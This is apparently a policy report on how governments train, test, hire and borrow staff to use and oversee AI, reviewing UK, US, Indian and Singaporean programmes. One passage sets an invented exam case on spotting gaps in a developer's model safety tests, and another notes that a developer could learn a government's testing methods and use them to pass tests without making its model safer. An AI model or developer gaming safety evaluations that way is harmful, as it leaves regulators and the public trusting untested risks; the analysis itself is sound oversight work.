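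The emphasis on use is deliberate. Reboot Democracy's summary of InnovateUS's first research report argues that public debate focuses too much on possible catastrophes and overlooks practical benefits, and that "we know far more about governing AI than about governing with it". That may be true of academic research, but it poorly describes what civil servants learn. The same organisations have taught a great many officials to work with AI, while hardly any programme of comparable size teaches them to govern it.

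### What happened to the scores

The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) is the most thorough study of a mass programme, though the programme taught data skills rather than AI. Every British civil servant was asked to spend seven hours learning about data between September and December. Almost 220,000 people registered, 42 percent of the civil service, and 82 percent of them completed the first online modules. Only 23 percent of registrants, about 10 percent of all civil servants, recorded the full seven hours. Some people probably learned in team meetings without logging the time, so the share who completed seven hours may have been higher.

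Analysts gave staff in one unit, the Government People Group, a multiple-choice test before and after the campaign. It covered calculations and concepts such as averages, so it came closer to measuring technical judgement than anything in the surveys on AI. The average score rose from 6.3 to 6.9 correct answers. In a separate survey across the civil service, participants' ratings of their own awareness and confidence rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

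Both increases were too large to put down to chance, but the study cannot show that the campaign caused them. It had no comparison group, so civil servants might have improved anyway, or done better the second time because they had seen a similar test before. Participation was also voluntary, and people who volunteer for a data test are probably keener on data than their colleagues. The Cabinet Office acknowledges these limits and calls the study a trial of its methods.

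The campaign's fourth aim was to improve public services and policy through better use of data. The analysts did not evaluate this because they judged the outcome too complex and too slow to appear in the time they had. They looked for a lasting rise in attendance at other data courses and found no meaningful change, but weekly numbers varied so much that they could have missed a modest effect.

For the next round, on innovation, the Cabinet Office dropped the knowledge test and relied on surveys and case studies that teams submitted. Its *Evaluating One Big Thing 2024* (2025) reports that 161,152 people, 39.2 percent of those eligible, completed a one-hour online class. The share who agreed that they understood how to apply the stages of innovation at work rose from 52 to 88 percent.

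That looks like a much bigger success than the 2023 gain of 0.6 of a correct answer, but only 60,404 people answered the second survey, compared with 151,869 for the first. If everyone who skipped the second survey had disagreed with the statement, the true figure afterwards would have been 35 percent, lower than at the start. That extreme case is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't answer. Even those who answered were reporting that they understood something, which is easier than demonstrating it.

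The Cabinet Office does not appear to have published any results for "AI for All". The study of the 2024 round came out eight months after the round ended, so one for 2025 could appear soon. If it only measures whether confidence has risen from 28 percent, it will not show whether civil servants have become better at spotting wrong answers.

### A trial with 115 people

The UK has also run a randomised trial of the Digital Excellence Programme, a set of online modules for senior civil servants and those close to that rank. The trial assigned people at random to training or no training, so that later differences could be attributed to the training. Apolitical delivered the training and ICF, a consultancy, ran the trial. Participants took three modules, on data culture, digital culture and confidence with AI. Most modules in the programme take three to five hours, and each comes with a one-hour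 live class.

Of the 158 people who signed up, 115 answered the final survey, 47 with training and 68 without. The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* gives these average scores:

| Measure | Trained | Not trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 153.9 | 144.8 | 9.1 |
| Data culture | 50.9 | 48.5 | 2.4 |
| Digital culture | 51.1 | 48.3 | 2.8 |
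| AI confidence | 51.6 | 48.2 | 3.4 |

The trained group scored about 6 percent higher overall, and the biggest gain was in AI confidence. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after survey because a general rise in interest in AI would have affected both groups.

The trial's weakness is that its scores come from participants' own accounts of their attitudes, behaviour and intentions, which nobody checked against their work. ICF found no suitable survey, so it wrote one based on government guidance about the digital skills senior officials should have. People who had just finished the course would have known which answers the guidance favours. Those who had not yet taken it knew they were still waiting, which may have lowered their scores.

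Dropout may also have been uneven. If random assignment split the 158 participants evenly, 32 people dropped out of the trained group and 11 out of the untrained group. Those who stayed in the trained group may have been unusually diligent people who would have scored well even without the modules.

ICF found no significant difference in productivity, which participants also reported themselves. This is only weak evidence that there was no effect. With groups of 47 and 68, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still useful gain.

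Participants' comments help explain why new attitudes might not change their work. About three-quarters agreed that the course gave them new information, but only 45 percent said they had practised what they learned on the job, and 32 percent had a chance to discuss it with other learners. They also wanted a newer AI module, because the existing one dated from 2023. A senior official who took it in 2025 was studying material written before companies widely sold AI agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves.

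One of the programme's aims, for senior officials to examine digital projects better by "asking the right questions", does come close to oversight. A trial could test this directly by giving both groups a flawed project report and counting the faults they find. ICF considers a full trial feasible and recommends that the government ask participants six months later how they have applied the training. Observing the questions they ask, as the few trials that measured officials' decisions have done, would be more informative.

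### 250,000 learners and one open question

InnovateUS has far more data than the British trial but a weaker design. Its October 2026 report uses 106,300 survey responses from before a course and 67,002 from afterwards, collected between June 2024 and May 2026. Blake (2026) notes in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* that respondents took part voluntarily and do not represent the whole government workforce, and that the surveys measured people's confidence and intended use, not what they later did.

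Before the courses, about 51 percent of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14 percent had tried it only outside work. Among those who did not use it, 28 percent said it did not apply to their role, 23 percent did not know how, and 19 percent were unsure whether their employer allowed it. A training course can help those who do not know how to use it. For those unsure whether they are allowed to, an agency could issue a clear one-page policy, which would probably be faster and much cheaper than a course.

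*NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use* (McCue, 2026) reports that inexperienced staff were also unaware of uses for AI beyond writing reports and summarising files. This matters a little for oversight too, because an official who thinks of AI as a tool for summaries may not take seriously a warning that a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

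After the courses, participants reported more confidence and found it easier to imagine practical applications, and beginners improved most. An earlier InnovateUS pilot in New York State had a similar result. Government Technology reported that 87 percent of participants had no previous training and that overall confidence in using AI rose by 36 percent. Neither the courses nor the pilot had a comparison group to show how much confidence would have grown without training as chatbots spread through office work.

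Confidence is also an awkward goal for officials who may later oversee AI. It helps a nervous clerk try a useful tool, but an official who becomes more confident without becoming more able may stop consulting specialists, and would still count as a success in a survey of confidence. In a better survey, participants would judge several AI outputs, some of them wrong, and evaluators would compare how sure participants felt with how often they were right.

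InnovateUS set up its research arm, the Observatory of Public Sector AI, partly to find out which investments in skills lead to better services and policies, according to The Living Library's report on the launch. The effect on everyday work and on residents is still an open question, according to Reboot Democracy's summary. The summary cites a Pennsylvania pilot in which 175 trained employees estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day, counting only the days they used ChatGPT.

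India has published less. When a member of parliament asked in March 2026 about timelines and measurable outcomes for bringing AI into government work, the minister replied that training was a high priority and that iGOT was delivering it. In its proposal, the Capacity Building Commission asks how governments might measure faster services, less bias and greater public trust, but it does not report that anyone in India has done so for the AI courses. The 70 million completions count attendance and cannot show whether an official learned anything.

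### When small gains add up

The Cabinet Office defends mass training by arguing that very small improvements can be valuable across a whole organisation. It cites earlier evidence that small, widespread changes may be worth more than large effects on a few people. This argument is strong when the training is for everyday use of AI.

Suppose "AI for All" persuades one participant in 200 to keep a confidential file out of a public chatbot. If 200,000 people take the course, it prevents 1,000 leaks. The modules take an hour, so preventing each leak takes 200 hours of staff time. That time may be well spent if a typical file resembles the one in Victoria, but not if it contains only the agenda for a staff meeting. Either way, the benefits add up, because each careful clerk prevents a separate mistake.

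Oversight decisions depend on the judgement of the few officials who make them. Suppose 50 British officials, about one in 10,000 civil servants, decide how to respond to frontier developers' safety claims. At One Big Thing's 2023 participation rate, 21 of them would take the course. Their scores on a basic test might each rise by less than one correct answer, and they would probably still be unable to tell whether a developer had worked hard enough to draw out its model's abilities. Improvement among the other half a million civil servants would not help, because they would not be making the decision.

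Participants in One Big Thing 2023 recorded about 567,000 hours of learning. Giving each of the 50 officials 200 hours of demanding instruction would take 10,000 hours, less than 2 percent of that total, so no government could plausibly refuse for lack of staff time. Good teachers would cost more per hour than an online module, though, and the officials could hardly spare five weeks at once.

Mass courses do have some indirect benefits. Generalists rotate, so the official who will review a model test in 2029 may now be working on school meals, and a mass course is the only AI training likely to reach her before she moves. Staff who know what an AI failure looks like may also report incidents that the centre would otherwise miss. And someone who has watched a chatbot invent a source will find it easier to believe that a more capable model can fail in unexpected ways. These benefits are hard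 to measure, and they depend on officials remembering an hour of instruction for several years. The official reviewing model tests would still need a proper course when she took up the post.

India's training platform can already recommend courses based on an official's current role, her record and the competencies she lacks. If someone wrote a course on judging model tests, the platform could offer it only to the few hundred people whose posts require it, without asking the other 15 million to take it.

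## Examinations, course tests and promotion

Civil services test people at recruitment and, less consistently, after training. Hardly any of these tests require an official to judge technical evidence about AI, although several could.

### At entry

India's Civil Services Examination covers little about AI. Its preliminary stage includes a paper on comprehension, reasoning and simple data interpretation, but candidates need only a third of the marks to pass it. The syllabus for the main written papers includes awareness of computers and robotics, along with space and biotechnology. Every candidate who reaches that stage also sits an ethics paper with case studies, so the examiners already know how to set and mark questions that call for judgement. A case about a doubtful AI safety test would fit that paper well, although a candidate who answered it very well might not work on AI for another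 fifteen years.

Britain recruits many of its future leaders through a graduate scheme called the Fast Stream. Applicants for 2026 entry took two online tests, one on workplace scenarios and one based on a case study, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Those who did well went on to a half-day assessment centre, where one exercise was to write a piece of advice. Of these tasks, writing advice is the most like making an oversight decision. If the briefing papers included a test report with an important gap, assessors could see who noticed it.

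Most Fast Stream schemes end with a final selection board, but the Digital scheme doesn't, so its recruits face much the same general exercises as future policy officials. The technical routes are also small. *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025), the government's recruitment data, lists 676 vacancies, including 42 in digital and 11 in cyber security. There was no shortage of applicants for cyber security, where 7,661 people registered for the 11 places.

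Singapore's Public Service Commission chooses many future leaders when they are about eighteen, based on their school results, psychological assessments and an interview. Anything they knew about AI at that age would be badly out of date by the time they held a senior post.

### Letting specialists choose specialists

American agencies hire for specific jobs, so they can test directly for the knowledge each job needs. For years, most asked applicants to rate themselves instead. In January 2021, 90 percent of competitive public job postings relied on a self-assessment followed by a personnel officer's review of the résumé, according to Nextgov's *Can better data improve federal hiring?* (2021). Applicants who rated themselves generously reached the shortlist, and managers often rejected everyone on it. *Improving Federal Hiring through the Use of Effective Assessment Strategies* cites an OPM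 finding that more than half of these shortlists led to no hire.

In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, tried a different method with OPM and described it in its *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019). Specialists in the field first meet personnel staff and agree on what a new hire must be able to do from the first day. They then read two or three pages of each applicant's work history and interview the promising ones by phone, with set questions. Those who pass have a second, more demanding interview. Personnel staff check that the specialists have recorded their reasons, apply the legal preference for military veterans, and send the manager a list of the applicants who passed.

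The first two pilots recruited IT specialists:

| Department | Method | Applicants found qualified | Selected from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Usual | 51% | 3 of 124 |
| Health and Human Services | Specialists | 22% | 7 of 36 |
| Interior | Usual | 95% | 0 of 73 |
| Interior | Specialists | 11% | 13 of 25 |

The usually cited Interior Department figures come from a single early recruitment and may be unrepresentative, but later results were also good. U.S. Digital Service's *Results* lists 17 recruitments with 6,450 applicants, of whom 933 passed, and all 17 led to at least one selection. The recruitment most relevant to AI, for data scientists across several agencies, had 62 vacancies, and 107 people passed. Agencies made 105 selections but got only 50 acceptances, so their main difficulty had become getting qualified people to accept.

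Nextgov reported that postings scored by specialists led to an offer 100 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for self-assessment. The comparison favours the new method because 14 of the 17 recruitments had at least seven vacancies. Suppose an agency has an independent 53 percent chance of filling each post. If it recruits for seven at once, it will fill at least one more than 99 percent of the time without changing its method. In practice one bad shortlist can leave all seven posts empty, but the number of vacancies probably explains part of the gap.

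A larger study, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Describing Candidate Assessments and Hiring Outcomes at DOI* (2023), found the opposite pattern in 1,154 recruitments at the Interior Department. When specialist panels were used, 62 percent of recruitments ended in a selection, compared with 72 percent when self-assessment was used alone. The panels also took 27 days to produce a shortlist, compared with 12 for self-assessment. The study can't show that the panels caused the lower selection rate, since managers may have used them for posts that were harder to fill. The jobs were also in fields such as forestry and hydrology, not data science. An unfilled post isn't always a failure, since the specialists may have been right to reject every candidate.

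Neither set of figures shows whether the people hired performed well in the job. OPM is still developing a measure of that, according to its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026).

The method also needs a supply of specialists. U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* reports that in the first pilots, eight specialists spent 57.5 hours each on a recruitment. At ten hires this cost $3,346 per hire, about a third of the federal benchmark, but an agency hiring its first AI specialists doesn't already have eight. It can share a recruitment with other agencies, as agencies did for the data science recruitment, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* notes that agencies that asked for shared recruitments were then slow to hire from them.

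Since 30 September 2025, US federal agencies have not been allowed to use self-assessments to rank applicants for most posts. In early 2026, about 34 percent of competitive postings used a technical or ready-made test, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has a target of 75 percent for the year. Most agencies will probably choose OPM's own tests, which it extended in March to every occupation in the main federal pay system. But these tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and reading. OPM acknowledges gaps for highly technical occupations and leaves agencies to develop or buy tests for AI roles. The Niskanen Center's *Beyond the checkbox* says that developing a test can cost more than half a million dollars and take many months.

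### After a course

In July 2025 India's government ordered every central government employee and every officer of the All India Services to complete at least half of their prescribed iGOT courses each year and pass a separate test. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Mandatory Course Completion and Comprehensive Assessment on the iGOT Karmayogi Portal* (2025) lists the courses for the national auditor's staff. Senior auditors must complete three of six courses. The one closest to AI is a general introduction to emerging technologies, which they can skip and still meet their target. Senior auditors would be good candidates for a course on AI model tests, because their work already involves questioning other people's evidence.

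The separate test is more demanding than a quiz at the end of a video. The Department of Personnel and Training's *Guidelines for Mandatory Course Selection and Comprehensive Assessment Upload on iGOT Karmayogi* (2025) specifies 48 to 50 questions in one hour, in four sections that range from easy questions to "higher order thinking skills". Officials must score at least half the marks in each section, so recall alone shouldn't be enough to pass. Ministries write their own questions, which should test whether officials can apply what the courses teach.

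Several features make the test easier than this suggests. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and officials can retake the test nine times. An official with a one-in-five chance of passing each attempt would have an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The questions come from a bank of 200 to 300. If each attempt draws 48 at random from 250, an official who fails nine times will have seen about 85 percent of the bank and can pass from memory. Officials who take the test alone at their desks could also ask a chatbot for the answers.

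The format matters more for oversight. A multiple-choice test can't show whether an official would notice a problem in a safety report without prompting, as she must when a real report arrives. Even so, India requires more than Britain or Singapore, neither of which has announced a test for its AI course.

### When completion counts

In December 2025, members of India's lower house asked whether the government had systematically linked promotion to completing iGOT training. The minister's reply, in the Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions' *iGOT Mission Karmayogi Platform* (2025), gave the number of users, courses and languages but mentioned no such link.

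Courses can still affect promotion indirectly. From the 2025–26 reporting year, an official's annual appraisal shows whether she completed her courses and passed the test. The Department of Personnel and Training says this has no direct bearing on her appraisal score, but the superiors who write and review the appraisal can see it, and appraisals count towards promotion. The Department of Telecommunications had already gone further in 2023, when it issued instructions to base some engineers' appraisals on their performance in iGOT courses.

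In Britain and the United States, officials usually move up by competing for a vacancy, so completing a course helps only if the panel takes it into account. Promotion for senior officers in Singapore depends more on how their superiors judge their performance and potential.

Rewarding completion is risky because an official who needs the certificate can play the videos in another window, skip to the end and guess at the quiz until she passes. Completions then rise without any gain in learning, and the ministry loses its only measure of whether training worked. Officials can be under intense pressure to finish courses. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that in September 2026 the state of Uttar Pradesh told all its employees to finish two courses by 4 pm on a single day and cancelled other meetings to make room. Nai Dunia's *CG के सरकारी कर्मचारियों के लिए अलर्ट* (2026) reported that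 a month later Chhattisgarh gave its staff until 31 October to take two courses on stress management and tied the progress reports to a ranking.

Clicking through would leave several traces in a platform's records:

- Many officials would finish a two-hour course in much less than two hours.
- Completions would bunch just before deadlines and in the shortest courses.
- People who had completed a course would do little better on an independent test than people who had not.

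During India's national learning week in October 2024, when officials earned points and departments competed in rankings, daily course completions rose to nine times their normal rate, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Consolidated Report* (2024). The most popular course, on the government's vision for 2047, had more than 307,000 completions, and "Yoga Break at Workplace" had 57,400. Officials may have completed more courses simply because they had time to study that week. The report counts 3.85 million hours of learning, or about 71 minutes per completion, but this doesn't establish how much officials studied, because a platform can credit a course's full length to someone who skipped most of it.

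The gap between course and test completion is more suggestive. On 7 April 2026, about 56 percent of officials had completed three or more of the courses that count for appraisals, but only about 18 percent had completed the separate test, according to the Department of Personnel and Training's *Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026). Officials who had clicked through their courses without studying would have good reason to put off the test, but so would busy officials who had studied properly, especially as the government had just extended the deadline to the end of the month. Comparing first-attempt scores with the time each person spent on the courses would separate the two groups. None of these documents gives those scores or records a case of officials clicking through, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

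### Prompt Royale

A test is much harder to click through when people have to produce something. Singapore's Prompt Royale is a competition in writing instructions for AI tools, run by the government's technology agency, GovTech. Thian reports in *Can a prompting competition unlock public sector AI literacy?* that more than 2,500 officers from 114 agencies took part in its third edition. They could attend 18 workshops over five months, and three finalists then competed live on four tasks. An architect from the housing board beat a firefighter and a school principal. None of the three had a technical background, but according to the organiser they could build a website within eight minutes.

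Judges scored the quality of the instructions and the results, as well as creativity, engagement and overall impression, and the audience also voted. Some of those marks surely rewarded showmanship, but the judges could see what each finalist was able to do, which they could not have learned from the number of courses each had completed.

They saw skill in using AI, since a finalist can tell at once whether the website works. GovTech could test oversight in the same format by giving finalists a flawed safety report and ten minutes to question the company that wrote it.

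### A case question on oversight

The following question would do the same in an ordinary written test. The company and its figures are invented.

> A company will release a new AI model in your country in ten days. It says the model poses no significant risk to hospital computer networks. Testers wrote 60 requests for help breaking into such a network, all in English, and made each one ten times. The model never gave usable help. A second AI model graded the 600 answers. When staff gave this grader 50 answers they knew were dangerous, it caught 40. The tests took place in March. In June the company gave the model the ability to write and run programs by itself. Several hospitals are waiting for a scheduling service that depends on the new model. Your minister will speak to the company tomorrow, but she has no power to stop the release. In no more than 300 words, advise her whether to accept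 the company's claim and what to ask for. Say what reply from the company would change your advice. You have 45 minutes.

Two markers score each answer separately. In each row, they give 0 marks for a weak response, 1 for an adequate one and 2 for a strong one.

| | Weak (0) | Adequate (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trials rule out | Says the model cannot help attackers, or that 600 is a large number | Says the failure rate could still be about 0.5 percent | Explains why the repeated requests and the grader's misses could raise this to about 6 percent |
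| How the test differs from the release | Remarks that no test is perfect | Notices that the trials came before the model could run programs | Explains that more trials of the March version would not help |
| What to ask the company | Asks for more information | Asks for new trials of the version it will release | Asks for skilled attackers to try that version with its new abilities, and how long they will have |
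| Advice | Accepts or rejects the claim without a reason | Suggests asking for a delay until the company has retested | Also offers a smaller request, such as releasing the model without the new ability for now, and says which results would change the advice |

An answer with 4 marks passes, and one with 7 or 8 is strong. An answer with no marks in the second row fails whatever its total, because its writer has missed the fact most likely to reverse the decision.

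In the first row, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5 percent. Counting only the 60 different requests raises the limit to 3/60, or 5 percent, and allowing for the fifth of dangerous answers that the grader misses raises it to 5/0.8, or about 6 percent. Candidates should be given the rule, since the purpose is to test whether they know when it applies.

Examiners would have to change the flaw every time, or officials would learn to look for a model that gained an ability after its tests. They should also include some cases where the company's evidence is sound and the right advice is to accept it. Otherwise an official could pass by objecting to everything, and would then hold up safe products on the job. Candidates should sit the test under supervision, because a current chatbot could probably write a strong answer.

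Marking takes more effort than it does on iGOT, but not much for a group this small. Two markers who each spend 20 minutes on an answer can mark 50 officials' answers in a combined 33 hours or so. A ministry could set the test when an official takes up a post that involves oversight decisions, and use her answer to decide what she needs to learn first.

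## Secondments and fellowships

An official who does badly on a test of oversight may need months to improve, but a developer may plan to release its model within days. In the meantime, her ministry can borrow someone who already knows how to judge the evidence.

Governments borrow people through secondments and fellowships. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person remains employed by their home organisation. A fellowship is either a fixed-term place in government for an outsider or a part-time study programme for a serving official. Some programmes called fellowships are secondments by this definition.

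Outsiders bring knowledge into government immediately but take it with them when they leave. Officials sent to a company or university are absent while they learn, but they bring the knowledge back. The host, the home organisation or a charity may pay the salary, and whoever pays may gain some influence over the work.

How much a secondee or fellow helps with oversight depends mostly on whether they build tools, advise or decide. An engineer can build an excellent search tool for a ministry without helping anyone there judge a developer's safety tests. An adviser can help if the deciding official listens. A decision-maker can act on the evidence directly, but a conflict of interest also does the most damage in that role.

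| Programme | Who moves | Term | Main work | Places for overseeing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Open Source AI Fellowship | Technologists into a ministry | 1 year | Building tools | None among the example projects |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of agencies, universities and some non-profits, in both directions | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Varies | No reliable count |
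| Singapore's industry attachments | Officials out to companies | Varies | Learning about business | No count found |
| India's lateral entry | Outsiders into senior ministry posts | 3 years, extendable to 5 | Deciding | 1 of 45 posts withdrawn in 2024 covered emerging technologies |
| US Tech Force | Technologists into agencies | 2 years, extendable to 4 | Building tools | Not on the published list of projects |
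| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologists into agencies | 2 years | Building tools | None among the three projects shown at its 2026 graduation |
| TechCongress | Technologists into congressional offices | 1 year | Advising | 16 fellows, with AI as one of several subjects |
| Imperial College AI Policy Fellowship | Serving UK officials | 9 months, part-time | Studying | None on frontier developers among the projects presented |

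### Borrowing from other employers

Britain's Open Source AI Fellowship places technologists in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for a year. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) requires applicants to work for a UK organisation and have a contract that outlasts the fellowship. The scheme reimburses up to £85,000 of their annual salary. Fellows therefore have a job to return to, which helps the department recruit them but makes it harder to keep them. The cap probably excludes most senior researchers at frontier developers, who earn far more.

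Fellows build open-source tools, such as assistants that process sensitive documents on government systems or software that emergency responders can use when a network fails. Someone who spends a year adapting a model for national security translation will learn a lot about where it goes wrong, so the department could sensibly ask for their opinion of a developer's tests. But none of the example projects involves judging a model.

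Meta, which develops large AI models, paid for the scheme with a $1 million grant to the Turing. The department that hosts the fellows also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests models like Meta's. The grant makes Meta a benefactor of a department that may later have to criticise it, though a grant for tools gives the company no say over the tests.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. The two organisations negotiate who pays. Companies cannot take part, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology could use this route to bring in a university computer scientist to test frontier models, but not an engineer from OpenAI. Excluding companies prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but also keeps out many of the people who know the newest models best.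 The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete data on these assignments, so it would be hard to count the ones that concern AI.

The National Science Foundation has long used the Act to borrow academics, known as rotators, to run its competitions for research grants. Rotators organise the expert reviews and recommend which projects to fund, and a permanent official approves the decision. They may not handle applications from their own universities. An AI oversight body could work the same way, with a borrowed academic examining a developer's tests and a permanent official deciding how to respond. Borrowing academics can cost more than employing permanent staff. The foundation's inspector general calculated that each of its 184 full-time rotators in 2012 cost on average about $36,000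 a year more.

*Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) found that after rotators returned to their universities, their colleagues raised considerably more research money than similar scientists who had no rotator among their colleagues, apparently because the rotators passed on what they had learned. This is evidence at Kirkpatrick's results level, although the gain went to the universities that lent the staff. A civil servant who returned from an independent AI testing organisation might likewise teach a whole team. An AI company's employee seconded to government could also return with a detailed understanding of how the government tests models, which the company might use to pass the next test without making its model any safer.

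Singapore has a tradition of placing officials outside government. Its Public Service Division arranges attachments to companies, mainly so that future leaders learn how businesses work, and the officers then return to government. A generalist who spent a year at an AI developer could learn things that no online course teaches, such as how much time a testing team actually gets before a release. But the attachments serve the whole public service and were not designed to prepare officials to oversee an industry.

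FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* reports that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is considering placing federal workers in companies, possibly starting with NASA.

### India's outsiders in senior posts

Most secondments in India are deputations, in which an official leaves her own service or state for a fixed period and keeps the right to return. Officers of the Indian Administrative Service regularly go on deputation from a state to the central government. The normal term for middle and senior posts there is four or five years, although governments often move people sooner. These officers are usually generalists, but a ministry can also use deputation to bring in a scientist from a public laboratory or a professor from an Indian Institute of Technology.

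India's lateral entry scheme brings outsiders into posts that career officers normally hold. The most senior are joint secretaries, who each run a division of a ministry and make or draft many of its decisions. When the government first advertised for joint secretaries in 2018, it received 6,077 applications for ten posts and selected nine people. By August 2024 it had made 63 lateral appointments at various levels, and 57 of those people were still in post.

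On 17 August 2024 the Union Public Service Commission advertised another 45 lateral-entry posts. One was for a joint secretary for emerging technologies in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is now preparing India's consultation paper on AI regulation. Three days later the government asked the commission to withdraw the advertisement. Opposition parties and some of the government's allies had objected that lateral entry bypassed the public employment quotas for disadvantaged castes, tribes and other groups. The government had treated each post as a separate specialised job, and quotas cannot apply to single jobs.

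The objection to recruiting outsiders for the 45 posts was about fairness, and had little to do with whether outsiders do the work well. India's usual quotas reserve 59.5 percent of posts, so they would have covered about 27 of the 45 if the government had treated the posts as one group. The government could recruit AI specialists this way if it advertised enough posts together for the quotas to work.

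If the emerging technologies post had gone to someone who understood model tests, India would have had a specialist with real authority over AI policy, which none of the American or British schemes in the table offers. But the appointee would have served at most five years, and might have spent most of that time on subsidies and research funding rather than oversight. The government has told parliament how many lateral entrants it appointed, but that number doesn't measure whether they made better decisions than career officers would have.

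### Tech Force and its predecessors

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies. Most were to be early in their careers and serve for two years, led by experienced managers from industry. The target for the first cohort was 1,000 people. OPM's director said "just about 500" were at work on 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

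FedManager's *Trump Administration Makes Tech Push as Agencies Lose Around 20,000 Tech Workers* reported that Tech Force received about 6,000 applications in its early months. In June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, offered agencies 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other schemes. But only about 60 Tech Force recruits had started work by then, and the Energy Department's chief information officer complained that bringing them in took too long.

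LawAI, a research institute on AI law, had warned in *US Tech Force* that agencies must pay fellows from their own budgets, and that security clearances usually take two to six months, sometimes longer. An older graduate scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, suffered from a similar split between the body that chose people and the agencies that hired them. OPM picked the finalists, then charged agencies $8,000 for each one they hired. On average over the scheme's last ten years, half the finalists found no federal job.

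Few Tech Force fellows are likely to work on oversight. LawAI notes that the programme's list of projects includes AI implementation, application development and data modernisation, but does not explicitly include testing frontier models. OPM described early placements as work to improve digital services and modernise old systems.

The Department of Commerce comes closest, because it contains both NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The department's *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) lists AI "governance frameworks" among the areas fellows may work in, but the first vacancies were for software engineers, data engineers and product managers. An executive order on AI security has since required Tech Force to recruit more cybersecurity specialists, according to FedScoop. These specialists would be well qualified to question a developer's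 tests of a model's hacking ability if an agency assigned them that work.

Oversight was one of the stated aims of the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge. In the five months after it began in October 2023, agencies reported more than 150 direct hires, and two fellowship programmes added 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. LawAI puts the total after a year at around 250. The task force's count did not separate people hired for oversight from those who would help agencies use AI. One of its showcase projects, a corps of 50 technologists at the Department of Homeland Security, was meant to use AI for tasks such as making air travel easier and combating child exploitation. Agencies said they needed over 350 more people than they planned to hire.

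The US Digital Corps, which began placing fellows in 2022, has kept most of its graduates in government. The General Services Administration (GSA) hires early-career technologists for two years and lends them to other agencies. Kuang (2026) reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87 percent of the 71 fellows who graduated in the summer of 2026, or about 62, took full-time government jobs. GSA (2024) reported that 95 percent of the first cohort's graduates stayed. Fellows who complete the programme can convert to a permanent post without leaving government first. People who apply for such a scheme may already want a government career, so the conversion route probably explains only part of the retention.

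More than 40 of the 70 fellows who joined in 2024 were due to work on AI-related projects, according to GSA (2024), but none of the three projects presented at the 2026 graduation involved AI oversight. In one, which involved another kind of oversight, two fellows built a public dashboard for the organ transplant system. Kuang, who directs the Digital Corps, credits it with reducing the number of organs that went to patients out of the proper order. This claim is at Kirkpatrick's results level, but there is no comparison to show what would have happened without the dashboard. Another team redesigned a government website for buying cloud services and estimated in its presentation that "engaged sessions" per user rose by 180 percent, as Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) reports. This measures how people use the website but doesn't show whether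 they made better decisions.

More senior technologists can become Presidential Innovation Fellows. The 2026 class has 17 fellows, spread across ten agencies, including NIST, for a year. GSA does not describe the NIST project, but its examples of fellows' work include helping to implement a law on reporting cyber incidents. A fellow who learned how to sort real cyber incidents from false alarms would have useful advice for an official setting up a similar reporting system for AI.

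### The arithmetic of short terms

Suppose 500 people join a programme each year, stay for two years, and need six months to learn how their agency works. Once the programme is running steadily, 1,000 people are in post, but the 250 who joined in the past six months are still learning, so 750 are useful. If everyone stays for four years instead, 2,000 are in post and 1,750 are useful.

Much of that gain comes from employing more people. A fairer comparison holds the number of posts at 1,000. With four-year terms, the government needs to recruit only 250 people a year. At any time, 125 people are learning and 875 are useful, compared with 750 under two-year terms. The government pays the same salaries and arranges half as many security clearances.

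Overseeing AI may take longer to learn than building a website, because newcomers have to understand the agency's legal powers and the AI developers as well as the agency's computer systems. If it takes a year, an agency with 1,000 people on two-year terms has only 500 who are useful at any one time, compared with 750 if the terms are four years. One-year fellows would leave just as they became useful. Singapore's Smart Nation Fellowship, launched in 2016, brought technologists into government for only three to six months, which may be long enough to build a prototype but is hardly long enough to learn to advise a regulator.

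Very long terms also have a drawback, because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date. Someone who left a developer in 2026 would understand that year's models very well, but by 2030 she might misjudge new ones nearly as badly as the generalists she came to help, unless her job let her keep testing them.

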